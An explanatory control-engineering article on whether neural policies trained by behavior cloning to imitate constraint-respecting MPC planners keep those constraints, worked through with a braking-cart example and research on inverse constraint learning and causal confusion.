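# Whether a policy trained to copy a constraint-respecting planner keeps the planner's constraints

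## How a planner obeys constraints and how a policy is trained to copy it

Engineers often use a planner to run a machine that must respect some limit, such as a top temperature in a reactor or a minimum distance from a wall. A planner is a program that predicts where possible courses of action would lead, rejects those that would break the limit, and begins carrying out the best one left. Planning is slow, so engineers commonly train a neural network to copy the planner's choices and then let the network run the machine alone. The network learns from examples of what the planner did. It is never given the limit, and it doesn't predict outcomes or reject actions, so the machine may or may not stay within the limit once the network takes over. Most of the evidence on this comes from control engineering, but the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has proposed AI systems with a similar design,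 in which the planner includes safety terms and the system learns fast responses from it.

### A cart and a wall

A system's state is a set of numbers that describes it at one moment, completely enough that knowing its past would not improve a prediction of its future. For a cart rolling towards a wall, the state consists of the distance $d$ left before a line the cart must not cross and its speed $v$ towards that line. Distance alone is not enough, because a cart two metres from the line may be parked or about to crash. The action is what the controller sets at each step, here the acceleration. A policy is a function that computes the action from the state without search. For example, a thermostat is a policy that turns the heating on or off based on the temperature.

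Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through the case of a cart whose brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². A cart at speed $v$ under maximum braking $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. For this cart, that is $v^2/4$, or 0.25 m at 1 m/s. If the line is only 0.15 m away, no action can keep the cart behind it, and replanning a moment later does not help.

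Lee's planner trades off distance from a target, speed and effort. If it instead minimized only travel time, the best legal plan would be to hold top speed for as long as possible and brake fully only when $d = v^2/4$. A cart with a top speed of 4 m/s would start braking 4 m from the line and stop exactly at it two seconds later, obeying the rule with no room to spare (ignoring the short delay between decisions).

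### The planning problem

The standard form of such a planner is model predictive control, or MPC: plan a few steps ahead, apply the first action, observe the new state, plan again. In the notation of the usual textbook, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, the planner in state $x$ solves

$$
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \;+\; V_f(x_N)
$$

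subject to

$$
x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \qquad x_k \in \mathcal{X}, \qquad u_k \in \mathcal{U}, \qquad x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f .
$$

The unknowns are the $N$ actions $u_0$ to $u_{N-1}$, where $N$ is the horizon. The function $\ell$ gives the penalty for each step, and $V_f$ gives a final penalty that stands in for the penalties after the horizon. The conditions below the sum are the constraints on the plan. The plan must start from the system's current state, and each predicted state must follow from the previous one according to the model $f$, so the plan cannot assume that the cart stops instantly. The set $\mathcal{X}$ holds the permitted states (the cart has not crossed the line), and $\mathcal{U}$ holds the permitted actions (no braking harder than 2 m/s²). The last condition requires the plan to end in a terminal set $\mathcal{X}_f$, which is explained below.

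Only $u_0$ is sent to the machine. Since each state leads to one first action (with some rule for breaking ties), the planner is a function from states to actions, which Rawlings and colleagues write as $\kappa_N(x)$. Writing this function out for every state is usually intractable, and MPC is appealing in practice because it needs the function's value only at the states the machine reaches. The student, the policy trained to copy the planner, has to learn this function.

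Rawlings and colleagues give an example small enough to write out the planner's whole rule for choosing actions. The state is a single number, with $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, actions between −1 and 1, a horizon of two steps, and a cost of half the sum of the squares of the states and actions. The solution is to apply $-3x/5$ when that lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise to apply the nearer limit. The graph of this function is a sloping line with two flat ends. A policy that learned the function could choose the planner's actions without using the model or the cost.

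### Which states have a legal plan

The feasible set is the set of states from which at least one plan meets all the constraints. One can compute it backwards from the terminal set in $N$ rounds, where each round collects every permitted state from which some permitted action leads into the previous round's set. For the cart, with a suitable terminal set, the feasible set is the states with $v^2 \le 4d$. A cart moving at 4 m/s is in the set when it is 5 m from the line. At 3 m it has not yet broken a constraint, but it is outside the set and will cross the line.

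Without a terminal set, a planner's own actions can lead to that second kind of state. Suppose the cart's planner has a horizon of half a second, and the cart is 2.5 m from the line and moving at 4 m/s. Full braking for half a second covers 1.75 m, so every predicted state is legal and the planner accepts the plan. The cart is then moving at 3 m/s with 0.75 m left, but it needs 2.25 m to stop. Lee makes the same point about the braking example in the notes, which has no terminal set: a plan that is legal over its horizon does not guarantee a legal continuation.

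The terminal set closes this gap if it is control invariant, meaning that from every state in it some permitted action leads to another state in it. For the cart, "at rest behind the line" is such a set, and so is the larger set $v^2 \le 4d$, because full braking reduces $v^2$ and $4d$ at the same rate. Suppose the planner has a legal plan ending in $\mathcal{X}_f$, applies the first action, and arrives where the model predicted. Removing that action from the plan and adding one at the end that keeps the state inside $\mathcal{X}_f$ gives a legal plan of full length for the new state. The optimiser may find a better plan, but the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the planner never gets stuck. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

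The argument assumes that the machine arrives where the plan predicted. Rawlings and colleagues warn that disturbances and model errors can destroy the property. A network trained to copy the planner can also destroy it. If the network's action differs even slightly from $u_0$, the cart ends up somewhere the old plan did not predict, and the shifted plan no longer shows that the constraints can be met from there.

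A drawback of terminal sets is that a smaller one shrinks the set of states from which the planner can start, as the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out. If the cart's planner must end every plan at rest and plans only one second ahead, it finds no plan at 4 m/s even with the wall 100 m away, since one second of braking removes only 2 m/s. Large invariant sets avoid this, but for nonlinear systems they are in general extremely hard to compute, according to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025). A common workaround is to let the plan miss the terminal set and penalize the miss heavily, in the hope that a later plan will meet the condition again, but the condition is then no longer a constraint.

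### Hard constraints and guardrail costs

A hard constraint rules out any plan that violates it, however good the plan is otherwise. A guardrail cost is a term in the objective that penalises unsafe predicted states, so the planner can still choose a plan that includes such states if it scores well enough on the other terms.

Engineers use penalties instead of hard constraints because a problem with hard constraints may have no solution in the current state. The planner then returns no action, and an auxiliary controller has to take over. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) gives this reason for replacing state limits with penalties proportional to the size of the violation. When the cart is moving at 1 m/s with 0.15 m left, a planner with a hard constraint returns no action, while one with a heavy guardrail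 cost brakes fully and crosses the line by 0.10 m, the smallest overshoot possible.

How large the penalty must be depends on its shape. In a toy example, let $z$ be how far past the line the cart stops, in metres, and suppose the planner minimises $(z-1)^2$ plus any safety term, so that without one it would stop one metre over. A hard constraint $z \le 0$ gives $z = 0$. If a linear penalty of $\rho z$ for positive $z$ replaces the constraint, the planner stops half a metre over at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho \ge 2$ it stops exactly at the line, because going any further would add at least as much penalty as it takes off the rest of the objective. With a squared penalty $\rho z^2$, the planner stops at $z = 1/(1+\rho)$, which is one centimetre over at $\rho = 99$ and never zero for any finite $\rho$.

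A guardrail cost with a finite weight can act like a constraint. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) uses the general result: a large enough linear penalty reproduces the behaviour of the hard-constrained planner whenever all the constraints can be met. In the toy case, the threshold of 2 depended entirely on how much the planner gained by overshooting. Doubling the value of haste doubles the threshold, so a weight of 3, which had worked as well as a constraint, now lets the cart through. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* notes that the property may fail when the linear term is too small, and that a very large term can also do harm. A student that faithfully copies a planner with too small a weight would copy its violations too.

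Limits on actions are much easier to enforce than limits on states. Rawlings and colleagues observe that action limits often describe the hardware, so the physical system enforces them if the controller does not. The cart's brakes, for example, cannot deliver 3 m/s², whatever the controller commands. Where the hardware allows more than the limit, clipping the student's output to the permitted range enforces it. Neither the hardware nor clipping stops the cart from crossing the line at the wall, since crossing is physically possible and each command can be within the permitted range. The main question is therefore whether the copied policy keeps the state limits.

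### Copying the planner

A policy is trained to copy an MPC planner because the policy runs faster. The planner has to finish an optimisation within every control interval, which rules it out for many fast machines and cheap processors. One alternative is to solve the problem in advance and store the answers in a table, but Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* that such tables grow exponentially with the horizon. A network replaces the optimisation with a single function evaluation, which is often orders of magnitude faster. Their review traces the idea to a 1995 paper by Parisini and Zoppoli, whose planner had no constraints.

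The simplest way to train the copy is behavior cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded pairs of states and planner actions. Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$
\hat\pi \;\in\; \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\| \, \pi(x_t^{(i)}) - \pi^{*}(x_t^{(i)}) \, \big\| .
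$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the planner treated as a function (the textbook's $\kappa_N$), $\Pi$ is the family of functions the network can represent, and $x_t^{(i)}$ is the state at step $t$ of the $i$-th run recorded with the planner in control. Training searches for the student $\hat\pi$ with the smallest total difference between its actions and the planner's over all the recorded states.

This formula contains only states and actions, not the set of permitted states $\mathcal{X}$, the terminal set, the model $f$ or the cost $\ell$. The planner worked out a full sequence of future states and checked each one, but the record keeps only the first action. For the cart, a training example is "4 m/s, 10 m: hold speed" or "4 m/s, 4 m: brake at 2", with no mention of a wall. The loss also weighs errors only by size, so an error of 0.2 m/s² adds the same amount at 10 m, where it is harmless, as at 4 m,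 where the planner had no braking to spare.

A perfect copy would be as safe as the planner, because it would brake exactly where the planner brakes. For linear systems with quadratic costs, such a copy is possible in principle. The planner's function consists of flat pieces joined together, as in the one-number example, and Ahn and colleagues note that a standard neural network can represent it exactly. Nonlinear planners can be harder to copy. Rawlings and colleagues give one with two state variables whose best action jumps between neighbouring states. In practice some error always remains, and Gonzalez Arango and colleagues conclude that the planner's guarantees are lost unless the copying method is designed to preserve them.

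### Three senses of "the constraint transfers"

Here, an action obeys the wall constraint if the next state is still in the feasible set, so that the cart can still stop in time. On the braking curve $d = v^2/4$, only full braking obeys the constraint, while far from the wall almost any action does. Given this definition, "the student keeps the planner's constraint" can mean three things.

1. The student obeys the constraint in the states the planner visits. Put the cart at 4 m/s and 10 m, or anywhere on the planner's braking curve, and the student's action is a safe one.
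2. The student obeys it in the states the student itself reaches. Suppose it eases off early on one run and finds itself at 3 m/s with 5 m left. The planner, which always arrived at 4 m/s, left no example of that state, and the student has to act safely there anyway.
3. The student obeys it in new conditions or after the limit changes. The track is wet and the brakes now manage only 1 m/s², or somebody has moved the wall.

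The behavior cloning loss directly addresses only sense 1, because it sums over the planner's own states. Ahn and colleagues describe how a student can do well in sense 1 but worse in sense 2. At the first step, the student faces the same starting states as in training and does about as well as it did there. Its small errors then put the second state slightly off the planner's distribution, and each further step can take it to states that the recordings cover less and less. Sense 2 determines whether the cart hits the wall in ordinary operation. It does not strictly require sense 1. A student that always brakes well before the planner would never visit the planner's braking curve, so what it would do there doesn't affect whether it hits the wall.

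Even a perfect copy can fail sense 3. On the wet track, the stopping distance at 4 m/s doubles to 8 m. A planner given the new figure starts braking 8 m before the line, but a perfect copy of the old planner still starts at 4 m and crosses the line at about 2.8 m/s. The planner has this advantage only if its model is corrected. Otherwise, it also starts braking at 4 m.

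## What the planner's actions reveal about its constraints

Behavior cloning doesn't give the student the planner's constraints, so the student can learn about the wall only from how the planner drives near it. Some recordings contain plenty of such driving, and others contain none.

A constraint is active in a state if the planner would choose a different action there without it. For the cart planner that minimises travel time, the wall constraint is active at 4 m/s and 4 m from the line, because the planner brakes there and would otherwise hold its speed. The constraint is inactive at 4 m/s and 60 m from the line, because the planner holds its speed with or without the constraint.

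### Two planners with the same recordings

Suppose two planners drive the cart towards the line at up to 4 m/s, but only the first has to stop before the line. An engineer records ten-second runs that start at 4 m/s with 100 m to go. Both planners hold their speed throughout and end each run with 60 m to go, so the two sets of recordings are identical. A network trained on them must still output an action at 4 m/s with 4 m left, and it cannot match both planners there, because the first brakes fully and the second doesn't brake at all.

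The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training uses only recorded pairs of states and actions.
2. Two planners that differ in one constraint produce the same pairs in every state where that constraint is inactive.
3. The same pairs and the same learning procedure produce the same student.
4. So if the recordings contain only such states, the student must fail to copy at least one of the planners wherever the two act differently.

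The premise about inactive constraints follows from the definition, and optimisation theory offers a way to check it for a given plan. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use the standard conditions that an optimal plan satisfies, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Write the constraint at step $t$ as $c(x_t,u_t) \le 0$. It enters the conditions through a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$, which measures how much the planner would gain from a slightly looser limit at that step, and the conditions require

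$$
\lambda_t \, c(x_t,u_t) = 0 .
$$

If the plan stays clear of the wall at every step, $c$ is negative at each one, so every $\lambda_t$ is zero and the wall terms vanish from the equations. The plan then satisfies the same equations as the best plan of a planner with no wall. When the model is linear and the cost is strictly convex, these equations have only one solution, so both planners choose the same plan.

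A wall can also change the plan without changing the recorded action. When the vehicle is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, a planner that looks four seconds ahead produces a plan that starts braking in 1.5 seconds. The recorded action is still "hold speed", which a planner with no wall would also choose.

### What the argument leaves open

Engineers can avoid this conclusion by using more than pairs in training, for example by adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the loss or by training on whole plans.

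Training on the same pairs can produce a different student each time, because it usually starts from random weights. But the probability of each possible student is the same whichever planner made the recordings. Where the two planners act differently, the student's chance of matching one plus its chance of matching the other is at most one, so for at least one of them the student is wrong at least half the time.

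The conclusion is only about copying, and a student that copies poorly can still be safe. A student that brakes 4 m before the line is safe under both planners' rules, since stopping at a mark on the floor only wastes time. But this works only if some action satisfies both sets of constraints. If the planner without a wall had to keep moving because another cart was following closely, braking would be dangerous.

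A student that has the planner's action for every state does not need the planner's reasons. Even a complete list of those actions would not settle what the planner's constraints were. A cart that never exceeds 4 m/s may have a planner with a speed limit, or one whose cost function makes higher speeds suboptimal. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, cite a theorem that shows this ambiguity is very general. Any continuous function made of flat pieces is, after a linear transformation, the solution of some optimisation problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. As an example, they write down such a problem for a small network with four hidden units. The problem's inequalities encode the bends in the network's graph and correspond to no physical limit. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine and its task stay the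 same.

### A network can represent the planner exactly

Neural networks are not too crude for the job, since they can copy some planners exactly. The one-number example from the textbook, where the planner applies $-3x/5$ and cuts it off at −1 and 1, needs only two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise:

$$
\kappa(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\tfrac{3}{5}x\right) - \max\!\left(0,\; -1-\tfrac{3}{5}x\right) - 1 .
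$$

At $x=0$ the formula gives 0, at $x=5$ it gives −1, and at $x=-5$ it gives 1, as the planner does.

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove that ReLU networks can exactly reproduce any planner with a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear constraints. For each action variable, the planner's piecewise affine function (flat pieces joined together) is the difference of two convex ones. Each convex function is the maximum of several linear formulas, which a ReLU network can compute exactly, so two networks per action variable are enough.

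Adding layers lets a network represent many more regions with few extra parameters. With two state variables and ten units in each layer, each additional layer adds 110 parameters and, by Karg and Lucia's formula, multiplies a lower bound on the number of regions the network can produce by at least 25.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. On recordings that end 60 m from the line, a policy that brakes at 4 m fits as well as one that never brakes.

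### What inductive bias can supply

A learning procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others when many fit the data equally well. Networks generalise because they have a good inductive bias, so pointing to that bias is a natural answer to the argument above.

Interpolation works well for filling gaps between recorded examples. Suppose the recordings show the planner starting to brake at 2.25 m when the cart moves at 3 m/s, and at 4 m when it moves at 4 m/s. A student that draws a straight line between these examples starts braking at 3.13 m when moving at 3.5 m/s. The correct figure is 3.06 m, so the student brakes only slightly earlier than necessary.

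The same preference for simple functions is harmful when the recordings end at 60 m. The simplest rule that fits them is "hold speed", which takes the cart across the line at 4 m/s. A designer who knew about the wall could choose a learning procedure that favours braking near it, but the knowledge of the wall would then come from the designer.

Bias can also favour the wrong input. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes shortcut learning in robots, where a policy relies on a feature such as the background texture because it is easier to learn than the object's shape and position. This can happen even when shape and position predict the correct action better.

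### Cues that accompany the expert's action

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, study students that rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. In their example, a network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car does not brake for pedestrians. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives better.

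The paper reproduces a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions. That network predicted held-out recordings of the expert better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse on every measure, with a distance of 145 against 269, 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests. When they added the previous action to the screen in the game Pong, the student predicted the expert better but scored fewer points.

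The previous action is a particularly common misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on it the copycat problem. If the cart starts at 4 m/s with 100 m to go and the planner makes ten decisions a second, the planner holds speed for 240 decisions and then brakes for 20. A student that simply repeats the previous action agrees with the recorded planner on 259 of the 260 decisions. Its one error is at the moment when the wall constraint becomes active, so when it drives the cart itself, it never brakes. An engineer who checked only agreement with the recordings would see 99.6%. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same combination of low error on recordings and poor behaviour in use.

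A policy trained to copy a planner is less prone to this problem than one trained to copy a human driver, because the engineer knows exactly which variables the planner reads and can give the policy only those. The problem can still arise when the policy works from camera images or a history of observations while the planner had the true state.

Finding out which inputs matter requires changing them and observing the result. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act under any assumption about which inputs were causes. They then compared the assumptions by letting the network act or by asking the expert about states where the assumptions led to different actions. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. A planner is easy to query as the expert because, as Ahn and colleagues point out, one can solve its optimisation problem at any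 state.

Newer and larger policies still have this problem. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot pulls a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the training data, each movement occurred more often with one background colour. A method that traces failures to individual demonstrations identified the horizontal pulls in front of a white background as the cause, and rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual content as unresolved even in pretrained vision-language-action models.

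### When someone changes the limit

A planner stores its limits as separate numbers. Karg and Lucia write the limits on states as $C_x x_k \le c_x$. An engineer can lower the top speed by changing one entry of $c_x$, and the next plan will satisfy the new limit if a feasible plan exists. The engineer may also need to recompute the terminal set. On the wet track, for example, the cart's safe set shrinks from $v^2 \le 4d$ to $v^2 \le 2d$.

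An engineer could also change the limit in the two-unit network above by replacing each 1 with the new value. A network trained from random initial weights generally has no such number to edit, so the engineer has to run the planner under the new limit, record new pairs and train again.

Some changes reach the student through its inputs. Suppose somebody moves the wall 10 m closer. If the student reads the distance to the wall from a sensor, its input is an ordinary state with a smaller $d$, and a perfect copy still brakes in time. If it reads the cart's position along the track, it starts braking at the old place, which is now 6 m beyond the line. Engineers can also make the limit itself an input and record the planner under many values of it. The student can then respond to a new value at once, as long as the recordings covered similar values.

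A student can also keep obeying a limit that no longer exists. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who demonstrate a task through an interface that restricts the robot's movements. The demonstrators reach the goal by inefficient routes, and a robot that copies their actions keeps those routes after the restriction is removed. The paper proposes learning a reward from the states the demonstrators reach instead of from their actions, so the robot can look for better routes.

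### Inferring the constraint from what the expert avoided

A learner can infer more from demonstrations if it also knows the expert's objective. If an expert in a hurry never took an available shorter route, something was probably wrong with it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents a method based on this inference. The method generates routes that would have scored better than the expert's, then looks for a forbidden region that rules them out while permitting everything the expert did. Such methods are called inverse constraint learning.

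Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a way to rank the possible constraints. They assume an expert who usually, but not always, picks high-reward routes. Under a set of constraints $C$, the probability of a permitted route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

$$
P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{permitted } \xi'} e^{R(\xi')} ,
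$$

and forbidden routes have probability zero. Adding a constraint removes routes from the sum and so makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

Suppose an expert can reach a goal through a gap (reward 0), around an obstacle (reward −1), or by a long detour (reward −3), and goes around the obstacle in all ten demonstrations. If all three routes were open, the probability of this would be about one in 700,000. If only the gap were forbidden, it would be 28%. If only the detour were forbidden, it would be about one in 500,000. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence that the gap is forbidden, but almost no evidence about the detour, which the expert would rarely have taken anyway.

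Forbidding both unused routes would raise the probability to 100%. Taken literally, the method would therefore always forbid everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit too little. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three free cells as blocked.

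Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to systems with random outcomes. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (ICRL, 2020) starts from the same likelihood and has become a standard comparison for newer methods.

### Many tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of a single task leave most of the world unvisited, and a learner can easily conclude that whatever is unvisited is forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by using several tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is cooking or cleaning. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward for each task under its current estimate of the constraint, then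 changes the estimate to penalise those policies as much as possible relative to the experts. It repeats these steps, and the behaviour that remains forbidden is behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that no expert chose.

One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The constraint learned from demonstrations of one task included walls that weren't in the maze and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The constraint learned from all ten tasks roughly matched the real maze. Training ten separate constraints and combining them did not work, so the benefit came from fitting one constraint to all the tasks together.

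Recovering a constraint completely takes far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible if there is a distinct optimal expert for every state-action pair and the constraint makes each expert give up reward. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, that means 400 experts. The researchers consider complete recovery unnecessary and prove a weaker result instead. With enough training tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from the same distribution. This average still allows a serious violation on a rare task.

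### Imitating without inferring the constraint

SCOPIL, the algorithm in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025), maximises the task reward while keeping the student's choices close to the demonstrated ones. It does not estimate what is forbidden, so it is not strictly inverse constraint learning, but it addresses the same problem and can be compared directly with inverse constraint learning methods.

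The task was to tilt a board so that a marble rolled into a hole without dropping below a line or entering a circle. From 40 demonstrated games, SCOPIL learned a policy that averaged 0.087 violations per game. ICRL averaged 1.54, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored the constraints averaged 1.99. The demonstrations passed the circle on both sides, but ICRL's marble tended to go through the middle. With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL's average rose to 1.71, and results varied widely between runs.

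All these games began from the same positions as the demonstrations. From new positions, SCOPIL violated the constraints more often. A variant that imitated more strictly had even fewer violations from the original positions, 0.035 per game, but failed to bring the marble to the hole from new ones. These results suggest that the low violation rate came mostly from staying near the demonstrated paths and much less from learning where the circle was.

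A follow-up by Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, addresses this trade-off more directly. Its new algorithm estimates how promising each action is from the task reward and an assessment of the state's safety, so the student can depart from the demonstrations when the reward justifies it.

### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

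Zhang and colleagues infer constraints without unsafe data. They first learn a model of the system from the demonstrations. They then make small random changes to the expert's actions and use the model to predict the result. If a changed sequence would have scored better than the expert's, they treat it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Finally, they train a network to tell these examples from the expert's.

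Suppose the expert's route is the best legal one, and a changed sequence of actions scores better when followed by its best legal continuation. The changed sequence must break a constraint, because otherwise it and its continuation would form a legal route better than the best one. In practice, the expert may not be perfect and the learned model has errors, so the method treats a better score only as evidence that the sequence breaks a constraint.

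On four simulated mazes, the forbidden region the method learned overlapped with the true one by 71% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area). The main competing method, which had also received possibly unsafe data, averaged 43%. A planner spent between 4% and 9% of its time steps in forbidden areas when it used the method's maps, and between 14% and 21% when it used the competitor's. Even with the true maps, it spent up to 6% of its time steps there, because the controller that followed the plan sometimes cut across corners.

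When the form of the constraint is known in advance, much less data can be enough. For a simulated running robot with a wall at position −3, a single demonstration gave an estimate of −2.98. For another robot with a wall at the same position, the estimate was −2.05. Zhang and colleagues connect this error to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions less well.

The method also requires a known reward, and its examples of forbidden behaviour are only as reliable as the learned model's predictions away from the demonstrations.

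### Constraints that nobody was tempted to break

All of the inference methods infer constraints from better options that the expert passed up. They find nothing when the expert had no reason to break a constraint. For example, if the cart's target lies 50 m before the wall, the planner stops at the target because driving on would lower its score. Even a learner that knew the objective and the cart perfectly would have no evidence of a wall.

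Scobee and Sastry tested their constraint-inference method in a simulated grid where the agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one. One constraint forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. No sensible route would use that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from 100 demonstrations was unsurprising, and the method did not detect the constraint.

Kim and colleagues consider it unnecessary to recover every such constraint, because a learner that pursues the same objective as the planner has no incentive to break them either. But this reasoning covers only the states that a learner has an incentive to enter. A student can also end up near the wall after a series of small copying errors, or because somebody has given the cart a new target closer to the wall.

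Engineers who copy their own planner usually know its constraints already, because they wrote them. They need inverse constraint learning mainly when the expert is a person, or a planner whose program they cannot inspect. For their own planner, they can use this research to decide which runs to record. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses starting points and goals for which the expert's behaviour would most reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Engineers can easily set such starting points and goals for a planner. If they set the cart's target beyond the line, the planner drives the cart up to the line and stops it there, and the recordings no longer match those of a planner with no wall.

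## How a small copying error breaks a constraint in familiar states

A student can break a constraint even in states it was trained on, because a small error in its action can be enough to cross a nearby limit. For example, a student trained on recordings of the planner braking before a line it must not cross learns to brake there too, but perhaps not quite hard enough.

### Braking at 1.96 instead of 2

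A faster version of the cart is moving at 10 m/s with 25 m left before a wall. The planner brakes at the maximum of 2 m/s² and stops after $10^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 25$ m, just as it reaches the wall. A student that brakes at 1.96 m/s² needs 25.51 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. A student that brakes at 2.04 m/s² stops after 24.51 m but exceeds the braking limit. Both students are off by 0.04 m/s², so they have the same squared error of 0.0016.

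After a tenth of a second, the soft braker has 24.01 m left but needs 24.03 m to stop under full braking, so it would hit the wall even if the planner took over at that moment. Its first braking action, taken in a state from the recordings, has already moved it out of the feasible set.

If the planner had to stop 1 m before the wall, it would start braking 26 m away, and a student that copied it with the same error would stop 0.49 m short of the wall. With this margin, the student would avoid the wall as long as it braked at more than about 1.92 m/s². Control engineers use the term "constraint tightening" for planning against a stricter limit than the real one.

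### Planners that leave no room for error

A planner adds no such margin by itself. If moving closer to a limit improves its objective, it does so, and the optimal plan often lies exactly on the constraint. A planner that also penalises hard braking may start braking earlier and leave enough slack that an error of 0.04 doesn't break the constraint.

Planners that minimise time are the extreme case because they tend to switch abruptly between the strongest permitted actions in opposite directions, and a smooth network needs many examples near the switching points to reproduce this. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, copied a planner of this kind that swings up a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

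For planners with linear models and quadratic costs, the action is a continuous function of the state, but it is made of pieces. Each combination of active constraints can have its own formula for the action, so the slope changes where a constraint becomes active. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control*, show a system with two state variables whose planner has 261 such pieces. They consider smoothing the planner by averaging its actions over randomly shifted states, but warn that the smoothed planner may violate state limits.

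In the cart example, suppose the planner brakes fully whenever it can no longer stop in time, and a student applies the average of the planner's actions over all positions within 1 m of its own. On the braking curve, the planner would brake fully in half of those positions and not at all in the other half, so the student brakes at only 1 m/s². It approaches full braking only about 1 m too late and hits the wall at about 2 m/s. Pfrommer and colleagues instead smooth the planner by adding a penalty that grows without bound as a plan approaches a limit, which keeps its plans within the limits.

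### Errors towards the wall cost no more than errors away from it

Squared error ignores the sign of an error, so it doesn't separate the student that brakes at 2.04 m/s² from the one that brakes at 1.96. It can even be lower for a dangerous student than for a much safer one. Suppose another student brakes fully but starts 5 m too early, so it always stops 5 m short of the wall. With ten decisions a second, it disagrees with the recorded planner on five decisions by 2 m/s² each, for a total squared error of 20. The student that brakes at 1.96 disagrees on 50 decisions by 0.04 m/s² each, for a total of 0.08, so its error is 250 times smaller even though it crashes.

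Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, trained students to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with limits on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Students trained on squared error broke a limit in 22.5% of runs, even though the runs started from the same range of states as training.

They then scored each student action by the planner's own cost. The loss was the cost of the best plan the planner could find starting with that action, including penalties for violations. The violation rate fell to about 9%. One version of this loss gave a slightly worse average running cost than squared error but fewer than half as many violations. A student can therefore get better at keeping the constraints without getting better at the task overall.

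### The average error and the worst one

One bad action in one state can break a constraint, however accurate the student is elsewhere. Training lowers the average error, and easy states can make that average very small. If the recordings start 100 m from the wall, the soft braker perfectly copies 75 decisions to hold speed, then brakes slightly too weakly in the next 50, and its mean squared error is 0.00064. If they start 1 km away, the error drops to 0.00008, but the cart hits the wall at the same speed.

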